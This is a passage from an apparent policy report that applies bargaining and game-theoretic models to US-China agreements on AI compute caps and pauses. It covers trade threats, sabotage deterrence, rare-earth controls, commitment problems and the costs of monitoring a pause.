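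The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model can also slow down together when they are level. A company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. The companies earn profits throughout and there is no final prize to win, so a close follower has less to gain from a sprint.

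A small gap is therefore mainly a problem for deals that give the leader victory. Rivals who are nearly equal have less time to respond to a secret advance, but that affects whether a cap would last, not whether both would prefer it to racing.

The upper limit on the gap carries over better, because a leader that expects to win easily will want more from any deal. How much the limit matters depends on whether the terms can change. In the shared example, the follower would reject a cap that split the value 70:30 if the leader's chance of winning were below about 0.58, and the leader would reject it if that chance were above about 0.89. These terms work only at a middle gap, as Stafford and Trager's do. But the surplus is 25 at every gap, so negotiators could still reach a deal outside that range by changing the split. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader always hands over one discovery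 for each new one. They say other ways of sharing might be better, and some of those might work at gaps where theirs fails.

Their point about cash also applies to the design of a cap. If China scrapped its data centres in exchange for yearly payments, it would have little leverage if the payments stopped. Under the MIRI draft, chips remain in monitored facilities in their owners' countries, which preserves more of that leverage. Paying China in chips that it physically held would also preserve it, but paying in remote access to American data centres would not. The features that make a payment more believable to Beijing also make it more dangerous for Washington to give.

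Plan A goes beyond the constant gap in Stafford and Trager's deal, because companies have to publish their algorithms and the two countries move towards parity in compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a reason to worry about this. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, subsidising the stronger developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, which brings the two closer together and leads both to cut corners on safety. By the same reasoning, a race that resumed after years of Plan A could be more dangerous than the one it interrupted. But that danger would also worsen both countries' alternatives to the deal, which would give them more reason to keep it.

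Jensen and colleagues also examine the effect of making compute more expensive for everyone, the closest these models come to an equal cap. Developers then buy less compute for both safety and performance research. If both kinds of research improve with the square root of compute, higher prices make the race between two identical developers safer only if a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of a safe outcome by more than 1%. A cap that exempted safety research would avoid this problem if inspectors could tell the two kinds of research apart.

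### What the model leaves out

In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower gains knowledge only through its own research or when the leader chooses to share it, but in reality knowledge also leaks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the follower starts six months behind and, in addition to doing its own research, closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap every month through diffusion. A government that waited for the gap to reach the right size might find that the gap had changed by the time talks began.

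The model also counts knowledge in whole units. For some values, the two states can agree even at a gap of 1, but Stafford and Trager suspect this may be an artefact of the counting. With finer units, there might always be some gap small enough for the follower to refuse. They intend knowledge to represent a single area of AI in which each discovery builds on the last, whereas the United States and China compete in chips, algorithms, electricity and robots, and neither leads in all of them.

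There are only two players, so nobody can take the follower's place. If a third country became a serious competitor after China had stopped, the United States would have to compensate it too, and the original bargain would no longer guarantee an American victory.

Finally, each state in the model is a single developer. The model covers private companies' research only to the extent that a government controls access to it. The discoveries that the United States would share in return for Chinese restraint belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stafford and Trager mention that governments can restrict exports of technology and even nationalise it. But blocking a company from selling its research to China is much easier than making it give that research away, and the model has no term for what the company would want in return.

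## The view that threats can make refusal costlier

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader rewards the follower for dropping out of the race. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) instead propose making it less attractive to stay in. They argue that China will not agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore think Washington should seek a deal that slows both countries, and be ready to threaten "throttling" to get it.

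Throttling could restrict almost anything China needs from abroad, most obviously advanced chips. It is a threat because China could avoid it by agreeing to a deal. China can't avoid chip controls that way if they are only meant to lengthen the American lead.

### What a threat changes

Suppose the leader threatens to restrict trade if there is no deal, and the follower believes it. Restricting trade would hurt both sides, so the value of the leader's alternative to a deal falls from 51 to 47 and the follower's falls from 19 to 11. The surplus from a deal grows from 25 to 37. The leader would now accept an equal cap, which is worth 47.5 to it.

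Only the leader had refused an equal cap, and the cap becomes possible because carrying out the threat would harm the leader too. Under Nash's solution, the threat improves the leader's terms from 63.5 to 65.5, a gain of half the difference between the harm to the follower and the harm to the leader. A threat that hurt both countries equally would leave the terms unchanged, and one that hurt the leader more would make its terms worse.

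A threat is more useful when both sides overrate their chances. In the earlier example of mutual optimism, the leader expected 59 from racing and the follower expected 39, so no division of 95 could satisfy both. With the trade threat, they would expect 55 and 31. That leaves a surplus of 9, so a deal becomes possible without either side changing its mind about who would win.

The threat still wouldn't make the follower accept a cap that froze the leader's ten-to-one advantage in chips. The follower values that cap at less than 9 and racing under trade restrictions at 11. The leader would have to threaten harm of more than 10 to get the follower to accept it. This fits Goldstein and Salib's advice to use the threat to get a mutual slowdown.

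The same threat could backfire if both countries had stopped training before the talks. Racing would then be an outside option, and without a threat the leader would get 51 because it could credibly walk out. If walking out also meant starting a trade war, it would be worth only 47 to the leader, less than the 47.5 it would get from an equal split. The outside-option principle then predicts an equal split, so making the threat would reduce the leader's payoff from 51 to 47.5.

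### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, describes a much harsher threat. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one state tries to achieve AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they consider losing unacceptable. A government that foresees this has little reason to try. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

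In the shared example, suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of ruining the winner's project and leaving both countries with nothing. Racing is then worth 23 to the leader and 7 to the follower, so the surplus rises to 65. A 7% chance of successful sabotage would be enough for the leader to accept an equal cap. Unlike the trade threat, sabotage improves the follower's terms, because the leader has more to lose. At 50%, the leader gets 55.5 under Nash's solution, down from 63.5.

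These figures leave out any war that sabotage might start. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about a race to superintelligence in which trailing players regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. It also cites two early critiques of this kind of strategy: Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack.

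The threat deters a rival only if a government can notice the rival's bid in time, is able to stop it, and is willing to risk retaliation. Noticing may be the hardest part, because AI improves gradually and no particular training run is obviously the bid for dominance, whereas nuclear missiles in flight are unmistakable. An essay in Lawfare argues that the AI competition has no end point, and that the only lasting way to win would be to disable the other country permanently. If so, there may never be a clear moment when sabotage is justified.

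Stopping the project may be difficult too. A state that lost a data centre could rebuild it or use the same research at another site. Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might prefer to steal the research and keep pace. The best defence against theft is to concentrate the work in a few very secure places, but that would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

If mutual sabotage did work as a deterrent, it could make a treaty less attractive. Suppose both countries held back for fear of sabotage, and that this was worth 52 to the leader and 30 to the follower. A cap worth 95 in total would then add only 13, and the leader would again refuse an equal share, because 47.5 is less than 52. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang may have described a substitute for a compute cap as much as a way to get one. Plan A tries to combine deterrence with a cap by placing each country's data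 centres where the other could easily destroy them.

### Denying chips to countries outside a deal

Washington and Beijing could also make threats together. A common objection to the MIRI treaty is that countries outside it could keep developing AI and overtake those that had stopped. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that these countries would need chips, which a coalition could deny them.

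The supply chain has other chokepoints where this might work, besides the few companies that design and make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the best chips require, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. The coalition would also stop outsiders from renting its computing power. Meanwhile, the chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

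MIRI's team proposes a treaty that would reward members with access to supervised computing clusters and offer poorer members technical help. Countries that stayed out could not sell AI services to members, and measures against any superintelligence project would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware. The treaty would also make it illegal for people in member countries to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world.

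For a country with no chip industry, this would make refusing quite unattractive. But the team assumes that the United States and China would both be members, so the threat can't be what persuades China to join. A coalition without China would be trying roughly what the United States already tries with export controls, against a country that makes some of its own chips.

The threat is also weaker against a large member that wants to leave. Under the draft, a departing country would have 12 months to help neutralise its own chip clusters and could face the same escalating measures if it raced for superintelligence. It is hard to imagine anyone forcing this on the United States or China. MIRI's team cites North Korea as a precedent because most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on it after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

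### Whether Beijing would believe the threat

If talks fail, the leader gets 47 if it carries out its trade threat and 51 if it drops it. A follower that can work this out will ignore the threat, and the alternatives will stay at 51 for the leader and 19 for the follower. If the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader would carry out the threat, it expects 15 without a deal, which is half the reduction it would expect if it were certain.

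The cost to the United States could be large. McFaul (2026) writes in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American business more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. Throttling would presumably be much narrower, but the companies affected would fight it. According to another Lawfare essay, Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

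Repeatedly postponing a threat also weakens it. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* includes a warning that Washington's successive 90-day tariff pauses were losing credibility as leverage. Chinese officials who have seen several deadlines postponed will reasonably expect the next one to be postponed too.

Beijing would find the threat easier to believe if the United States would benefit from carrying it out. In the example, restrictions that raised the leader's chance of winning by 5 percentage points would offset the loss of 4 from imposing them. A larger increase would make the restrictions worth imposing even after the talks had failed. Restrictions on chips could plausibly raise the leader's chances that much, but tariffs on clothing could not.

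But a leader that benefits from restrictions will be tempted to keep them after a deal. China has to believe both that refusing will hurt it and that agreeing will spare it that harm.

Washington could also bargain with the controls it already has. Offering to lift a restriction that lowers China's payoff by 8 gives it as much reason to sign as threatening a new one of the same size. China appears interested. At the official US-China dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, the American delegation was made up of technical experts sent to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called those controls the biggest constraint on their AI.

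The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless wants Washington to reject any "chips for safety" deal. It has good reasons, since China could use the chips to catch up and then ignore its safety commitments. But this position has the same drawback as Amodei's plan to keep the controls, because the controls would hurt China whether it signed an agreement or refused.

Congress could make both the threat and the promise easier to believe by passing a law that automatically imposes restrictions if there is no pacing agreement by a certain date, and lifts them once there is one. A president could still ask Congress to repeal the law, but that would be harder than letting a deadline slip.

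### China's rare-earth controls

China has a threat of its own. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use some of these metals in powerful magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

In April 2025, China began requiring case-by-case licences for exports of seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. It also claimed control, for the first time, over products that foreign companies make outside China with Chinese rare earths. The United States has long applied the same kind of rule to semiconductors.

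Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, and each side then suspended some of its controls for a year. China suspended the October measures and a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States suspended its affiliates rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

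Each side lifted only some of its restrictions. China kept the April licences, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China also kept a ban on selling such goods to American military users. The United States kept most of its controls on advanced chips.

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both governments extended them by only two months. The American rule and the Chinese rare-earth controls are due to return on 10 January 2027 unless the governments act again, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) and Global Rift report. Wang reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) that the ban on gallium and the other metals is suspended until 27 January.

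Suppose the follower in the example answers the trade threat by restricting its minerals, which costs the leader another 8 and the follower another 3. The alternatives fall to 39 and 8. The table compares this with the other threats:

| Situation | Alternatives (leader, follower) | Surplus | Nash's terms (leader, follower) | Leader accepts an equal cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, or one nobody believes | 51, 19 | 25 | 63.5, 31.5 | No |
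| Trade threat | 47, 11 | 37 | 65.5, 29.5 | Yes |
| Trade threat with retaliation | 39, 8 | 48 | 63, 32 | Yes |
| 50% chance of successful sabotage | 23, 7 | 65 | 55.5, 39.5 | Yes |

With retaliation, the leader's terms are slightly worse than they were before anyone made a threat. The two countries gain much more from a deal, but only because they would lose much more without one. If the chance of a deal was 50% before the threats, and the countries carried out every threat whenever talks failed, the threats would have to raise that chance to about 74% for the two countries together to come out ahead.

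The truce of 2025 fits this pattern fairly well. Each government used its controls to get the other to suspend some of its own, which returned both to roughly where they had been, and neither obtained any limit on AI.

Chinese pressure seems to have restrained Washington afterwards. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says the administration decided to sell China more AI chips because of the same fear of trade disruption. American threats to restrict trade are less credible if American officials are this worried about China's response.

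On 16 November 2026, two days before Trump was due to travel on to Shenzhen to meet Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules anyway. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, and exporters will need one to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

 *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks over new chip export* (2026) reports that Beijing promised to take any countermeasures necessary.

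A week later, Beijing extended its suspension of the metals ban instead. Its threat may have been a bluff, or it may be waiting to see whether Washington enforces the new rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry had promised countermeasures if Washington did so. The two-month extension lets Beijing wait without giving up much.

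Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) predicts that American policy will stay muddled, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing to strict controls. If so, Beijing will have trouble telling which American threats to take seriously.

### Finding other suppliers

The political scientist William Norris argues that economic pressure works only if the target needs the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, can't buy the same thing elsewhere, and can bear the consequences of giving in. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that applies these conditions to the United States and China, concludes that a decade of American tariffs and export controls met none of them. Between 2017 and 2024, for example, China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies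 bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan.

For now, a threat to cut off chips would hurt, because chips are much harder to replace than most goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls since the Cold War, describes how the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and able to produce only limited numbers of usable chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a forecast that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, amounting to less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce.

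But such a threat also gives China a reason to make sure the next one won't work. Suppose the follower develops its own supplies, so that trade restrictions would cost it 2 instead of 8, while still costing the leader 4. Threatening restrictions would then reduce the leader's share under Nash's solution from 63.5 to 62.5, so the leader would do better not to make the threat. American manufacturers have the same reason to look for rare earths outside China.

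Rhodium Group's forecasts show how much depends on whether China succeeds. It compares strict American controls with a more permissive policy that lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, and estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than China in 2030:

| Chinese chip production | Permissive policy | Strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
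| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Carrying out a threat to move from the permissive policy to the strict one would more than triple the gap if Chinese production grows slowly, but would not double it if production grows quickly.

### Whether a deal made under threat would last

China may refuse to give in even when giving in would leave it better off. The China Focus essay argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential, and that the image of a China that refuses to bow to foreign powers has made self-sufficiency popular at home. Goldstein and Salib's demand has an advantage here, because Xi could present a slowdown that also bound the United States as a bargain between equals, which would be much harder with a deal that kept China second.

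The follower's share also affects how long it will keep the deal. Suppose it accepts a share worth 15 because racing under trade restrictions would give it only 11. If the leader later loses the will or the ability to restrict trade, racing will again be worth 19 to the follower, and it will want to leave. If its share were worth more than 19, it would still prefer the deal without the threat. The leader can use the threat to get the follower to negotiate, but should be wary of using it to push the follower's share below what racing without restrictions would give it.

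An equal cap would avoid that problem, since the follower gets 47.5, but the United States would be tempted to leave. It accepted the cap only because refusing meant a costly trade fight, and it would get 51 if it could leave without starting that fight. The law that made its threat believable would therefore also have to cover its own withdrawal, requiring an American president who abandoned the cap to restrict trade with China.

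## The view that no limit would last once alternatives shift

Sceptics of arms control argue that any limit is at risk once the parties' alternatives change, just as a deal made under threat is at risk once the threat fades. Each government signs because the terms beat its best alternative at the time, but that alternative keeps changing. China might learn to make better chips, American voters might elect a president who worries less about AI, or researchers might find a much cheaper way to train models. If that happens, no court can force China or the United States to comply.

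A successful pause would itself change the alternatives. Suppose safety research during a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe in the shared example from 20% to 5%. Racing is then worth 61.5 to the leader and 23.5 to the follower, and the surplus falls from 25 to 10. Both would still prefer Nash's terms of 63.5 and 31.5, but by much less than before. Ending the pause may be fine if the risk is that low, but it becomes a problem if only one government believes the risk has fallen that far.

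The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. It also doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical. An essay in War on the Rocks replies that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Both are generalisations about past treaties, and formal models are more useful for working out when a limit on AI would fail.

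### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

A state has a commitment problem when it can't credibly promise to keep terms it will later want to break. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when this prevents a bargain even though both sides know all the facts. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits. Either can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the total.

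Suppose a weak state expects to become stronger soon. It would like to avoid a fight by promising its rival generous terms for years, but the rival discounts the promise because it knows the state will demand better terms once it is strong. The most the weak state can credibly offer is everything today plus whatever it won't be able to take back later. If the rival can secure more than that by fighting now, it fights. Powell's condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period.

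In the shared example, the surplus is 25. Suppose that soon after the two countries sign, the follower's chance of winning a resumed race jumps from 0.3 to 0.65. Racing would then be worth 47 to the follower, so it would demand at least that much, leaving the leader at most 48. The leader can get 51 by racing at the start, so it won't sign. The agreement becomes unacceptable to the leader once the follower's chance would rise above about 0.61. At that point, the follower's alternative has risen from 19 to 44, an increase equal to the surplus.

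A slower shift does less harm. If the same jump came halfway through the deal, the leader could in principle take the whole value for the first half and 48 for the second, an average of 71.5. So a deal that improves the follower's alternative, as Plan A would by publishing American training methods, is easier to sign if the improvement comes late.

Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are a modern example, because a country that wins a concession on chips bargains from a stronger position next time. Bargaining can break down over a single concession that shifts power a great deal, such as handing over a mountain pass, but small concessions with small effects needn't cause a breakdown. If fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, Powell's formula puts the dangerous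 shift at 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. By this reasoning, selling China a few more chips each year threatens a deal less than a single transfer of research that closes most of the gap.

Better information doesn't solve the problem. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and went to war after it became more certain. The exchanges of data that would correct mutual optimism could likewise convince one government to race while it still has the advantage.

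Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't limit its own future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes. A compute cap could work in the same way, because if it restricts the chips and research that would decide a resumed race, it also limits the shift in alternatives. This is probably the best answer to the sceptics, provided each country can tell whether the other is keeping to the cap.

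### Inspections that a government cannot afford to allow

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that inspections can make a deal unacceptable. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but if they also see military weaknesses or other secrets, the inspecting state may do better by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

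Coe and Vaynman find that some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn about compliance and nothing else. With perfect monitoring, a state that broke the deal would face the same response as if there had been no deal. Its rival would lose nothing by signing, and both would save the cost of an arms race until then.

Iraq shows how badly arms inspections can go wrong when they also threaten the inspected country's leader. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States could be sure of that only if inspectors saw Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that was responsible for both hiding the weapons and protecting him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspections that endangered Saddam.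 American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles got around the problem by narrowing the inspections. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty was much more limited. At one production site, it let inspectors use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

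For AI, the difficulty depends on what the agreement limits. Large data centres resemble the battleships of the 1920s, which the great powers could count without inspectors. Small clusters and algorithmic research are more like the aircraft factories of that time, because they are hard to distinguish from permitted activity. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that conceals more, so the problem is likely to be worse for China. But American companies' data centres hold trained models and code that China would want to see.

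If both governments trusted a neutral inspector, it could report whether each country was complying and nothing else. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that a change of leader or social unrest can also lead rivals to try an agreement by making them unsure enough of each other, with either light monitoring or very intrusive inspections.

### What cheating is worth and what monitoring costs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when the sceptics' problem would arise. In his model, two countries agree to stop advancing AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. At each review, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower can accept it or go back to racing. If the follower accepts, each country then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret.

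Survival is worth 1 to each country and control of the technology is worth another 4. The countries split control evenly if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. This gives four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
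| Break out: it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Wait: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and no evidence shows what survival or control is worth to a government. The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

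Monitoring changes this if it detects a breakout in time. The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of detecting the breakout in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is no better than cooperating once p reaches about 32%.

The response window is the time available. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average, the chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383, the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5. A 12-month window therefore requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

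Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by at most that much. Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. This much monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. In any shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than it gains from the pause.

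Deterrence in this sense is quite weak, because a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it. To cut that chance to 10%, a government would need about 0.19 findings a month over a 12-month window, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Even when monitoring is affordable, a mutual race remains possible because neither country wants to be the only one pausing.

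The cost of 27 covers money and other resources but not the danger of exposing secrets. Coe and Vaynman instead assume that inspectors' budgets are negligible and that the harm comes from exposing secrets. A real agreement would involve both the expense and the danger, so with the same inputs it would probably fail sooner than in Gan's example.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader, and its own research is much slower.

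During the pause, both countries go on acquiring chips. Their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
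|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They can sustain the pause only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Neither country has cheated by then, and the follower's models are as far behind as they were on the first day.

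A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within a fixed time would not account for this change. Detection after ten months is soon enough if the follower cheats from the start, but if it begins cheating at month 12, it overtakes the leader 8.61 months later, before inspectors detect it. For a longer pause, the detection deadline must get shorter over time, or the restart must be scheduled earlier.

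Because growing compute shrinks the window, a limit on chips should help more than a limit on training alone. If the stock of chips doubled every three months instead of six, the pause would last only until month 10.9. If the stock didn't grow and algorithms didn't improve, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. Under Plan A, compute would double every five or six months from 2030 to 2033 and about once a year after that. The slower rate would help the plan's pause in the late 2030s, but that pause has to last about five years.

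The date also depends on what counts as a decisive breakout. In Gan's example, the leader loses once the follower overtakes it. But even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's own research is too slow to keep it ahead. The sceptics' case therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for sabotage or an attack.

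### What makes a pause last longer or fail sooner

Most changes to the inputs move the date by many months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader, not 81% | 2.5 |
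| Follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Cannot start |
| Leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 60% | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause is sustainable for as long as a breakout could succeed. A breakout can no longer succeed after month 31.8, because the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up.

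Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with the leader's compute but six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that at the original price, but both would at half the price. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put one of them ahead. A pause could then work only if winning required a much larger lead. If it required a 12-month lead, the pause would last until month 12.4, but if it required a six-month lead, the pause could never start.

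A cap that moves the two countries towards parity is more attractive to the follower, but in Gan's model it also speeds up a breakout. Negotiators who want equal caps would have to spend more on inspections than those who want to preserve the American lead.

Unequal stakes shorten a pause for a different reason. A country that expects a small share of control gains less from cooperating and more from seizing everything. Under Gan's formulas, the 70:30 split from the shared example requires a window of about 16 months, longer than the 12 available at the start. A follower with poor prospects might be eager to sign a pause but also be the party most likely to break it.

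Matched safety research has the opposite effect. The follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. Gan's simulations suggest this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the example, this lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and the necessary window falls to 5.44 months.

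### When a race is too dangerous, or not dangerous enough

In the shared example, more danger always makes a deal easier to sign, but it can also make the deal harder to sustain, because the deal relies on the threat of restarting the race to deter cheating. The main example assumes that a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the chance is 80% in the physical scenario behind Gan's model. At 80%, racing would be worth −0.2 (0.2 × 3 − 0.8). Waiting can't be worth less than that, so a government that discovered a breakout would do better to let the rival win. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

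Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race more survivable. After 6.1 months, the threat to restart the race becomes believable, and the pause is then sustainable until month 10.4. Two governments in this position would have to get through the first six months with nothing to stop either from cheating.

If the full-speed scenario instead carries a 25% risk for a single country, a race between the two carries 28%. The threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth less, so neither government will pay much for inspections. The pause then lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

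The high-risk result depends on the assumption that restarting is the only possible punishment. A government could also respond to a breakout with trade restrictions or sabotage, which the game leaves out. But the game assumes that a finding is public and truthful, and that the other side acts on it whenever doing so is in its interest. If the National Institute for Public Policy is right that Washington tends to overlook violations, Beijing would have less to fear from being caught.

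### What a better alternative does to an existing pause

Gan holds the value of racing constant while the pause runs. The following figures are this report's own calculation. They use Gan's formulas and catch-up times, change only the follower's payoff from racing, and keep the leader's at 1.0:

| Follower's payoff from racing | Window needed, in months | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
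|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.2 | About 22 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 1.2 | 8.9 | About 11 |
| 1.5 | 14.3 | Cannot start |

Raising the payoff from 1.0 to 1.2 reduces the follower's gain from cooperating from 1.5 to 1.3, so it will pay for less monitoring. The higher payoff also reduces the follower's loss from getting caught, so more monitoring is necessary. Together, these effects shorten the pause by about eight months. At a payoff of about 1.4, the necessary window is longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

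The follower's payoff could rise this much for ordinary reasons, such as better domestic chips. Safety research could also raise it. If that research cut the risk of a race from 40% to a third and nothing else changed, racing would be worth 1.2 to both countries, and the pause would again end near month 11. If only the leader's payoff rose to 1.2, the pause would last longer, until a little after month 14.

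The first row offers some support for threats and export controls, since making a race worse for the follower adds about three months, but halving the cost of monitoring adds 13 months.

The two governments could also respond to a shift by changing the terms, although Gan's game doesn't let countries renew or renegotiate the deal. They could give some of the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating to whichever country had become tempted to leave. Powell's condition suggests that this works until a shift exceeds the surplus, so a slow improvement in Chinese chips should be much easier to accommodate than a sudden breakthrough.

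### Entering a deal and holding one

Stafford and Trager's model, in *The IAEA Solution*, is mainly about which gaps in knowledge make two states willing to enter a deal. Gan's model is about how long two states that both want a pause can maintain it. The gap stays constant in both models. In Stafford and Trager's model, this is because the leader shares old discoveries, and terms that suit both states in one round still suit them in the next. In Gan's model, it is because both countries pause, but growing compute makes the gap easier to close.

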